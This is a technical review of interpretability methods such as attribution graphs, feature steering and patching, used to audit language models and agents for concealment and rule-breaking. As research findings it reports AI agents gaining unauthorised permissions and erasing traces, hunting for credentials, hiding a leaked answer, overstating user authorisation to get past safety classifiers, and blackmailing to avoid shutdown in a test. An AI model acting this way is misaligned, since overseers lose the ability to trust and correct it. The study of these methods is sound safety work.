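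Another benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers more goal-like behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, but did not test circuit tracing. An automated investigator questioned 56 models with planted behaviours. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with a tool that generated varied openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little. For most of these models, then, varied prompting would be a better first step than searching for suspicious features.

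All of these audits looked for something that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary considerably with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A natural goal might also never produce a revealing word like "Chocolate" to start a graph from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from an internal direction for a general action, such as making a particular suggestion, though they note that few researchers have tried this.

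## Routes into tool calls and concealment in agents

An agent acts through tool calls, such as a command to edit a file, and may write thousands of tokens before the call that matters. Each attribution graph in the earlier examples explains one token, usually after a short prompt. But an agent's suspect behaviour can extend over many turns (messages from the user, the model or a tool), and concealment may leave no token to trace.

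### Why an agent's actions are harder to trace

Suppose an agent hits a permission block in its third turn, writes that it will find another way, and makes a forbidden edit in its ninth. A graph traced from the file path in that edit will probably lead back to the written plan, which is now part of the prompt. It can't show what made the agent write the plan, because the model's own earlier tokens enter the graph as embeddings, just like the user's words, and embeddings have no incoming edges. If a "concealment" feature acted only by shaping the plan, the graph of the edit will omit it. The researcher needs to trace another graph from the point where the plan first departs from an acceptable one, and may have to repeat this for several turns.

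Long sessions also produce very large graphs. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) calculate that a 250-token conversation has about 128,000 candidate nodes, assuming 128 active features per token at each of four layers. At that density, circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 features equals the number active across about 15 tokens. The same researchers note in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* that many of the active features are also irrelevant to safety because they track syntax or exact wording.

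If an agent leaves an awkward fact out of its final summary, researchers can sample many summaries, pair those that mention the fact with those that don't, and calculate each feature's Δ-attribution.

### What fired while Mythos Preview broke rules

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines real agent sessions, mostly by recording which features fired. It also applies gradient attribution and steering to features from one layer, but does not build a full attribution graph. Gradient attribution gives each feature's total contribution to an output, but not the route it takes through the model. For steering, Anthropic added a direction to the residual stream at every token and sampled new continuations.

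The sessions came from early versions of the model.

| What the agent did | Features that fired |
|---|---|
| Looked for files about how its task would be scored | "strategic manipulation", during the search |
| Ran commands outside the tools it had been given | "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass", as it considered and carried out the idea |
| Emptied files that it had no tool to delete | "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", as it considered the idea |
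| Searched for credentials it did not have | security risks and data leaks, growing stronger as the search became more invasive |
| Gave itself extra permissions and removed the traces | backdoors and malware while planning; strategic manipulation during the clean-up |

An alarming feature can accompany a fairly harmless act, as it did when the model emptied the files. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug, and emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic was still concerned, because rewarding an action that the model represents as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company fixed some of the problems its monitoring found, but never used feature activity as a direct training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating those features.

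In the credential search, features for risk fired alongside features for persistence. One fired after each failed attempt, others marked a fallback or a change of approach, and one that responds to phrases like "jackpot" grew stronger as the search began to succeed. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk. This is plausible, but the feature activity alone doesn't establish it. To support it, a graph would have to connect the persistence features to the next command and the risk features to a weaker, competing refusal.

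Feature activity was equally ambiguous when a safety classifier blocked the dangerous permissions setting. A "policy violation" feature fired both when the agent first tried to include the setting and when it agreed that the block was right. The classifier also caught the agent's workaround, and the agent then wrote a clean script.

### A leaked answer

One session involved concealment by omission. The agent's instructions prohibited it from reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The agent submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around the number to avoid suspicion.

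No worrying features fired when the agent wrote the search, so Anthropic considers the leak accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation then fired as the agent chose the interval. This order suggests that the agent decided to conceal the leak only after it happened.

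When the agent reasoned that the leak was unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" fired. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic also says the leak was an accident, so the excuse was at least partly true. The features may have been responding to the agent making an excuse, whether or not it was honest.

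A graph can target the first digit of the interval that differs from an honest interval. The failure to disclose the leak has no such digit to target. Anthropic reports no steering for this session or for the one in which the agent removed the traces of its extra permissions. The concealment features were active in both sessions, but whether they shaped the cover-ups is unknown.

### What made destructive actions more likely

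Anthropic did test what causes destructive actions. It collected real sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files. It cut off each transcript just before the destructive step and let the model continue. The model was generally less likely to take the step if it stopped to reason first.

Anthropic then steered the model with features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from the model's activity on stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors come from comparing its activity under prompts that give it different personalities. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personas such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, positive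 emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable pauses for thought.

Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected. A search for alarming labels would not have flagged "relaxed". The influence of "relaxed" also seems to depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning before acting, so a graph traced from the destructive command could miss much of that influence.

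### The dual role of transgressive-action features

Steering features linked to rule-breaking, such as "unsafe and risky code", had mixed effects. Anthropic attributes this to a "dual role". At low activity, such a feature may bring the forbidden idea to mind and make the model more likely to act on it, but at high activity, the feature's negative connotation may trigger guilt or refusal, which can override the action.

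Anthropic also compared the direction of the "unsafe and risky code" feature with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But those three had a similarity of only 0.13 to the feature, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so no single emotion makes up much of it. This comparison supports the dual role less strongly than the steering results do.

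If the explanation is right, a graph from an ordinary session may show only the route into the action, because the features that lead to a refusal might stay below their thresholds until the flagged feature becomes more active. The researcher would need a second graph from a session in which the flagged feature is more active.

Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. A route traced in one version of a model may therefore not exist in the next. Post-training also made cheating on tasks and overeager actions more common, and concealment and destructive actions slightly less common. Anthropic had difficulty attributing these changes to particular features. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the misbehaviour.

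### What changed in later system cards

The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists attribution graphs among the practical tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic reusing the Mythos Preview monitoring procedure as an established method.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the Opus 4.7 assessment. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review, which mentions that suppressing evaluation awareness (Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested) increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. A refusal traced during a safety test may therefore depend partly on the model treating the situation as a test. In Mythos Preview, 7.6 per cent of turns in automated safety tests showed evaluation awareness, compared with seven of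 about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, puts more emphasis on what the model represents but does not put into words, such as awareness that it is misbehaving or that its work is being graded. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

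The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, even though Anthropic's analysis indicates that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about four pages of analysis of the model's internals, compared with about 30 in the Mythos Preview card. In monitored internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs and were attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal.

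The same model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

If a model can control its written reasoning, a monitor needs a way to check that reasoning against the computation behind it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to look for unfaithful reasoning, meaning written steps that misreport what led to the answer.

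CIE-Scorer first selects a few tokens from each sentence, because tracing every token would take too much computation. It favours tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain and tokens whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence or the model's next predictions. It then traces a graph back from the last selected token, using only source features at the selected positions. A small neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers. For comparison, the system averages the model's internal activity over the whole sentence at a middle layer and converts that average into a list of the same length.

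CIE-Scorer links the sentences into two networks, one based on the graphs and one on the averages, and measures the mismatch between them. The mismatch score rises if either the sentences or the connections between them differ. The researchers trained the system on labelled examples to give faithful reasoning a low score and unfaithful reasoning a high one.

They tested it on reasoning written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares its accuracy with that of a language model judging the text and of CRV, an earlier method that traces circuits at every token.

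| Type of question | Language-model judge | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | ran out of memory | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Algebra | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| Biomedicine | 70.2% | ran out of memory | 78.0% |

CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV and traced about a third as many tokens. When unfaithful reasoning was invented to justify an answer already chosen, as with Haiku's cosine of 0.8, it mainly found mismatches between individual sentences, but when the steps did not properly connect to the question or answer, the mismatches were mainly in the links between sentences.

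The accuracy figures measure agreement with human annotators, who assigned labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness and could not see what had caused the answer. The comparison network also comes from the model's internal activity, not directly from the words. The system did not always transfer to new subjects. When training or testing involved algebra, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was usually less than half that of a system trained on the subject being tested.

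An agent can also conceal something from the user while reasoning honestly. After the leak, Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Even a perfect detector of unfaithful reasoning would not flag that sentence, because it states the motive. CIE-Scorer would be more useful for finding answers where the reasoning does not match the computation. A researcher could then trace those answers feature by feature.

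### Tracing whole turns

Der and colleagues shorten the analysis in a different way, by treating each turn as a unit. They average the residual stream across each turn's tokens and train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the average. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from word to word and keeps properties of the whole turn. When they ran a chatbot's wrong answer to a number puzzle through the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary features responded to digits and arithmetic, while turn-averaged features responded to the answer being wrong.

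A judge model chose turn-averaged features over the strongest ordinary features as the better description of a turn 80 per cent of the time. But it was less accurate at picking the right turn out of ten from the turn-averaged features (74 per cent, against 95 per cent from the ordinary ones), because they lack distinctive details.

In a turn-averaged attribution graph, each node is a feature active on a whole turn. A ten-turn conversation has about 5,000 candidate nodes however long the turns are. The edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in the same or a later turn is:

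W(A→B) = (1/n) × Σₜ a(A,t) × (d · gₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens in A's turn, a(A,t) is A's activity at token t, and d is A's direction. The gradient gₜ estimates how much B's average input would change if the residual stream changed at token t. For a turn-averaged feature, the activity is the same at every token. If that activity is 6 and d · gₜ averages 0.5, the edge is +3.

The method can trace back from a feature of a whole turn, so it does not need a decisive token. In one 14-turn conversation from a public chat dataset, a chatbot went from refusing to complying, then to repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues traced back from a feature for repetitive text and found strong input from a feature for jailbreak prompts. They traced that feature back to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. Tracing with ordinary features combined over each turn led to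 "chemical compound names" and "JSON". This is one conversation, and the researchers selected the final chain by hand.

They also tested whether the graphs could identify which instruction a response drew on. They wrote a system prompt with 12 instructions and asked eight questions, each designed to call on one instruction. The relevant instruction's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the share for the instruction to show the working rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per cent. Ordinary features gave similar results. The same comparison could help show whether an agent's forbidden action drew on the rule against it, though the signal would probably be small.

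To check the edges, Der and colleagues slightly raised the source features in 300 conversations of two to six turns and measured the effect on the targets. The direction of the effect matched the sign of the edge almost every time, but they tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, where the sign is probably easiest to predict. The size of the effect matched the edge less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. This match also weakened as conversations grew longer, and an agent's session can be much longer than six turns.

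Two further scores, completeness and replacement, measure how much of the computation the features explain. Both are calculated on unpruned graphs. Replacement is the share of routes from the prompt to the output that pass only through features. Turn-averaged features scored lowest on both measures at every conversation length, ordinary features came second, and a nested dictionary scored highest. In the nested dictionary, half of the features are trained to reproduce the turn's average, and all of them are used together to reproduce individual tokens. Both scores rose with conversation length for reasons the researchers have not established, so a high score in a long session may not mean that the graph explains it better.

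Averaging could also hide a brief act of concealment. If a concealment feature adds 10 units at each of three tokens in a 600-token turn, its average contribution is 0.05. The autoencoder keeps about 128 of the strongest features per turn, so it would probably drop a signal this weak. In the session where Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions, the concealment feature fired as the agent wrote a single line. A turn-averaged graph could help find the turns that led to that line, but tracing the feature would require token-level features.

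## Comparing a feature's downstream connections across many prompts

A graph of one agent session may show a "concealment" feature feeding a misleading code comment, but not whether the feature would do the same in another session. That connection may depend on the wording of the prompt or on which other features were active. Connections that hold across many prompts are better evidence of a feature's usual role. They can also help a researcher choose which of several similar features to trace first.

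### How much changes from prompt to prompt

Graphs for related prompts share much of their structure. Palit and colleagues found that their probe-targeted graphs differed in their outlying features but shared a core that became active early and persisted through the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how rewording the instructions in text-rating prompts affects a model's circuits, which in this study connect whole model components, not features. In one task with Qwen2.5-7B, the original and reworded circuits shared 74.9 per cent of their combined edges. Circuits built from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent, and random circuits by less than 5 per cent, so the rewording made little difference.

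*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines the graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It sums each feature's scores over all token positions in a prompt, scales the total by that prompt's median, and pools the results. One version of the pooled score favours features that recur across phrasings, and another favours those that stand out on any one phrasing. The method discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This reduces noise, but it could also discard a flagged feature whose role changes with the prompt, which may be true of the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview.

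A feature's effect on the output can vary more than its circuit does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of the output tokens changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features for operations, such as copying an earlier word, had scattered effects, probably because the output depends on the word being copied.

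Concealment may be more like copying than like recalling a fact, since what the model hides depends on the task. A concealment feature could then affect different output words on every prompt while always feeding the same later features. In that case, a list of those later features would describe the concealment feature better than a list of output words.

### The virtual weight between two features

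An edge can include paths through attention, which vary with the attention pattern, and a direct path through the residual stream at one token position. The direct path's strength, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight, is the same on every prompt.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already separated this fixed weight from the source's activity for per-layer transcoders. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is:

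V(i→j) = (Σₗ dₗ) · e

Here dₗ is the vector that source feature i writes at layer l, and e is the direction that target feature j responds to. The sum runs from the source's layer through the layer just before the target's.

### Interference

Every such pair of features has a virtual weight, even if the two never fire together, and many of these weights are large. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trace the problem to superposition. A model packs many features into a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and unrelated features become connected. The model gains nothing from these connections, which the researchers call interference weights. Anthropic's team turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights.

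Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer test model and checked the features' connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together in this sample. Some of these pairs might fire together on other text, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a one-layer model. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher cannot remove interference by ignoring small weights. For some features, though, the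 largest weights were the useful ones. A feature for Chinese text, for example, connected most strongly to pieces of Chinese characters.

Safety researchers may not be able to ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think it probably matters less than the model's useful connections, but say this view needs serious scrutiny. Interference may help explain adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. A connection from a concealment feature might do nothing on ordinary text but matter in a jailbreak.

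### Weighting connections by shared activity

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference with target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For source i and target j, it is:

TWERA(i→j) = (E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) × V(i→j)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two features, and E is the average over the tokens in a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, weighted toward tokens on which the target fires strongly. The researchers chose this weighting because a feature's weak activity often has little to do with its main meaning.

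Suppose the target, a "harmful request" feature, fires on only three tokens in the sample, with activations of 10, 5 and 5. The source, a "concealment" feature, has activations of 4, 2 and 0 on the same tokens. The products of their activations add up to 50 and the target's activations add up to 20, so the fraction is 2.5. With a virtual weight of 0.2, the TWERA is 0.5. If the concealment feature also had a virtual weight of 0.9 to a feature for recipes, but the two never fired together, that connection's TWERA would be zero.

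In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had many large virtual weights to unrelated features. Ranking its connections by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Lindsey and colleagues also used connections across many prompts to study Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal features.

### Two features about green

Goel and colleagues used TWERA to investigate why inhibiting only one of their two "green" features changed the model's answer about the colour of grass.

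The feature with no effect feeds features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that represent colours in computer code. One of these predicts the next digits of a hex code, and another recognises code that sets a colour. The feature that changed the answer feeds a wider range of features for naming colours in different languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

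If this reading is right, the first feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The connections had thus helped them find a prompt on which an apparently inert feature has an effect. A flagged feature that does nothing on one prompt could likewise matter in a different kind of task, and its downstream connections may help identify that task.

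A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result. Three features all seemed to concern blue, but one fed features for colour in general, and another fed features for red, green and blue as a set. Only the third consistently fed features for naming the colour blue. Inhibiting it changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting either of the others did not change the answer.

### Ranking look-alike features

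To test whether this works more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar activating examples and promoted tokens, but only one of them changed the model's response to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to have that effect. The researchers varied the information it received about each feature and repeated the test with the features in different orders.

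They scored the position of the correct feature as (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 means it always came first and 1 means it always came last. Random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
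| All three | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. Adding promoted tokens barely helped. Adding downstream features helped more, but the gain was still modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, and 0.355 to about 2.1.

The test was also small. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in one of the ten groups would change the average by about 0.1, roughly the whole improvement. Every group also contained exactly one feature that worked, but an auditor's set of suspicious features may contain several that matter, or none. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

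It would also be useful to compare with a gradient calculated on the prompt itself. Guo, Li and Chen tested such gradients on four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted in 91 to 97 per cent of cases whether the output would become more or less likely. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 per cent.

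In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9 per cent chance of completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that an activity-based method ranked first hardly changed this, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the chance to 40.3 per cent. The gradient closely predicted both results, so it may be the better guide to which feature matters on a single known prompt. TWERA is more useful for suggesting what a feature might do on untried prompts.

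### Two features about desperation

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test. In this test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know whether amplifying any of them would make the model blackmail the person to avoid being shut down.

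The two features they show in detail have similar activating examples and promoted tokens. According to the researchers, one feeds features for describing a willingness to act, and the other feeds features for acting on it. Amplifying the second moved the model from refusal to blackmail, but amplifying the first or any of the other candidates did not. Like the first feature's connections, those of the other candidates suggested they were about discussing desperation.

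An auditor needs to make a similar distinction about a flagged feature. The features for discussing desperation behave like features that fire because the subject has come up, while the other feature can drive an action, even though their labels would probably have been very similar.

But this is a single example the researchers selected, and Haiku did not attempt blackmail until they amplified the feature. The result shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, not that it was already supporting a plan. Since Haiku usually recognises the test, amplifying the feature may have worked partly by weakening that recognition. A researcher could check this by measuring whether the features for recognising a test became less active under steering.

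### Connections that TWERA can miss

TWERA handles suppression poorly. Suppose a "concealment" feature has a virtual weight of −0.8 to a feature for a forbidden tool call, and always keeps the tool-call feature off. The two never fire together, so the TWERA is zero and the connection disappears from the list. The connection would appear if the suppression sometimes failed, so TWERA could miss a flagged feature's role as a safeguard when the safeguard works best. The raw negative weights would include the connection, but they also include interference.

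TWERA can also exaggerate weak connections. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values because the features often fired strongly together. A concealment feature and a refusal feature might fire together simply because both respond to dubious requests. Comparing the TWERA with the raw virtual weight would help identify such cases.

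TWERA also leaves out attention, so it covers only the path within one token position. Haiku's harmful-request features often fire just after the user's message. If a concealment feature fires within the message, its TWERA connections could therefore omit its main route into a refusal. If features for a planned action fire at the same token as the concealment feature, those connections would remain, and a feature that works as a safeguard could look like part of a plan.

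Attention can also cancel a connection that looks important. Turner and colleagues examined a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. The feature depended on the current token and on signs of code earlier in the text, even though its largest positive virtual weights came from the token's position. Attention supplied an input almost equal and opposite to the one from position, so the two together added little more than a constant.

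Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA depends on the dataset used to calculate it. A sample with few agent sessions could miss connections that a concealment feature uses mainly in tool calls. A researcher could calculate TWERA separately for ordinary conversations and agent sessions, then compare the results.

Their own method, CircuitLens, keeps the contexts separate instead of averaging over them. It samples 100 passages on which a feature fires, some strongly and some weakly, and groups them by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to its activation. It can also identify which words the feature helped the model generate afterwards. For a concealment feature, CircuitLens might separate passages where a user asks for help hiding something from those where the model itself is hiding something.

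## Testing a traced route by changing the feature

An attribution graph, or a list of a flagged feature's usual connections, gives the researcher a hypothesis about what the feature does. To test it, the researcher changes the feature in the real model and checks whether the features along the route, and then the output, respond as predicted. The results can be misleading, because removing a feature that matters can leave the output unchanged, and strong steering can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use.

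### Writing down the predictions

Predictions should be written down before the experiment, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Suppose the graph shows a "concealment" feature feeding "harmful request" features, which feed refusal features, which make the response more likely to open with "I". If the graph is right, lowering the concealment feature should weaken the refusal features and make a refusal less likely, and raising it should do the opposite. If the feature instead drives a plan, lowering it should weaken the features for the planned action and make the corresponding tool call less likely. If it fires only because the subject came up, changing it should have no more effect than changing a random feature.

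The predictions need to cover the intermediate features as well as the output. If refusal becomes less likely but the refusal features stay as active as before, the concealment feature must be acting by another route.

Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of check on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph had one route to "basketball" from Jordan's name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features at the start of either route made "basketball" much less likely, but affected the features at the start of the other route less. Two parallel routes should produce this pattern, which the output alone could not have shown.

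In their tests on the sum 36 + 59, the graph predicted which route would weaken more reliably than it predicted the model's answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the route that computes the last digit and left the route for the approximate total mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

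### Constrained patching and the choice of layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the real model, some of the activity at layer 3 may result from activity at layer 2. If the researcher changes the feature's contribution at layer 2, part of that change then carries through to layer 3, so changing the contribution at layer 3 as well counts that part twice.

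Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, work out the altered MLP outputs for the whole range from the original run, and hold the MLPs to those values. After the end of the range, the model runs normally. If the feature's activity is a and it writes the vector dₗ at layer l, multiplying its activity by M changes that layer's MLP output by:

(M − 1) × a × dₗ

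Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution. Setting M to −1, as the researchers often do, subtracts the contribution twice, leaving an equal contribution in the opposite direction.

The MLP outputs inside the range are fixed, so the range has to end before the layers where the researcher expects a response to the change. In the acronym prompt, for example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and above. The researchers expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range covered more of the later features. But a range that ends early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers, so no single range includes its whole effect.

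An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range and so includes their reactions. But it has to encode and decode the features repeatedly, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it limits indirect effects.

Constrained patching also confirms almost any direct edge, because freezing attention makes the edge a fixed linear effect. Lowering the source is then nearly certain to lower the target, and certain to if the patching range ends at the target's layer. In the concealment example, a fall in the harmful-request features is therefore very weak evidence for the route. A stronger test is whether the refusal features and the opening "I" also respond.

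### Random features and several strengths

Any large change to a model's internal activity can disrupt its behaviour. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with a feature selected for its link to refusal, and separately with a random feature.

| Steering | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | Harmful prompts from a mixed set refused |
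|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| Random feature | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Refusal feature | 51.6% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

Changing the random feature almost eliminated refusals of harmful prompts, so if changing a concealment feature stops a model from refusing, that alone is poor evidence that the feature supported the refusal. An increase in refusals is harder to produce by accident. But changing the refusal feature made the model refuse about half of the harmless XSTest prompts, so the feature seems to promote refusing in general rather than the recognition of harm.

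The random controls should resemble the feature under test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random sets with the same number of features as the tested set, and random directions. For ablation, the control features should be active at the same token, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses such controls, and finds that setting random active features to zero occasionally made the model's choice of article worse.

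A single random direction may not be enough for comparison. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from "social" events in stories, at six strengths. At a strength of 32, the one random direction used as a control lowered the measure of social content by 7.8 percentage points. Steering towards or away from social events still had much larger effects, ending 33.9 points above the random direction and 24.9 points below it, respectively. But another random direction might have behaved differently, and the study describes using only one as a limited control.

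Testing several strengths shows whether an effect grows steadily or appears only far above the feature's normal activity. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried coefficients from 0 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the smallest one that shifted the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Rewording the prompts had shifted the rate by 3 to 4 points in pilot runs, so a smaller threshold could have counted noise as an effect. If no coefficient shifted the rate by ten points, the study recorded the feature as needing a coefficient above 20, not as having no effect.

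The study also excluded incoherent outputs before calculating the rates. This is sensible, but researchers who do it should report how many outputs they removed at each strength, because if they removed most of them, the rest provide little evidence about the feature.

The strength needed also depends on how many features the researcher changes together. In the acronym example, changing a group with only one feature had a minor effect on the output at a factor of −1 but a clear effect at −5. Some flagged features, such as "unsafe and risky code" in Claude Mythos Preview, can push towards either the action or refusal, so a test at one strength might find only one of these effects.

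### How well graphs predict the results

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs with interventions on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured how much the later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means no agreement. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a high influence score but no ablation effect, or a low score but a large effect.

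The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which links to test, but many individual predictions will be inaccurate. The correlation also measures only the size of the effects, not their direction. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, which constrained patching confirms almost automatically.

The researchers also made identical changes in the local replacement model and the real model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on internal activity. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised error, which is the squared difference relative to the squared size of the effect, was about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with that similarity would have an error of 2 − (2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the replacement model seems to get the size roughly right and the direction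 mostly right at that layer.

The match gets worse with each further layer. The direction of the effect drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed, while the real model adjusts them as its activity changes.

A concealment feature in the middle of a model may be many layers away from the refusal or tool call it influences. Over that distance, the graph's prediction of the effect's direction is more reliable than its prediction of the effect's size. The researcher can test the route in shorter stages, for example by changing the harmful-request features directly and measuring the refusal features.

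### Frozen or free attention

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so Ameisen and colleagues usually hold them fixed during interventions too. When the model runs normally, however, changing a feature can also change the attention patterns.

Freezing attention can greatly change the result, as it did in a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku's partial answer to a disguised harmful request. With the "new sentence" features switched off, the model mostly refused directly when attention was frozen, but kept complying when attention was free to change. Someone who ran only one version of the test might therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who ran the other about whether switching off these features makes the model safer.

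Both tests are therefore worth running. The frozen test shows whether the route works as the graph describes, while the free test is closer to what would happen if someone suppressed the feature in a deployed model. If the results disagree, an important part of the mechanism runs through attention, and the graph cannot explain it.

Freezing attention can also hide a feature's ability to trigger a refusal. In another test on the same request, switching on a feature for the specific danger could make Haiku refuse immediately, but only when attention was not frozen.

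A stricter version of the test also freezes the other features, so that only the direct effect on the output remains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used this version and found that amplifying the planning features made the correct article less likely as often as it made it more likely, which showed that these features act largely through later features. If a concealment feature also lost its effect in this test, that would be evidence that it depends on the later features in the route.

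### When a real cause looks inert

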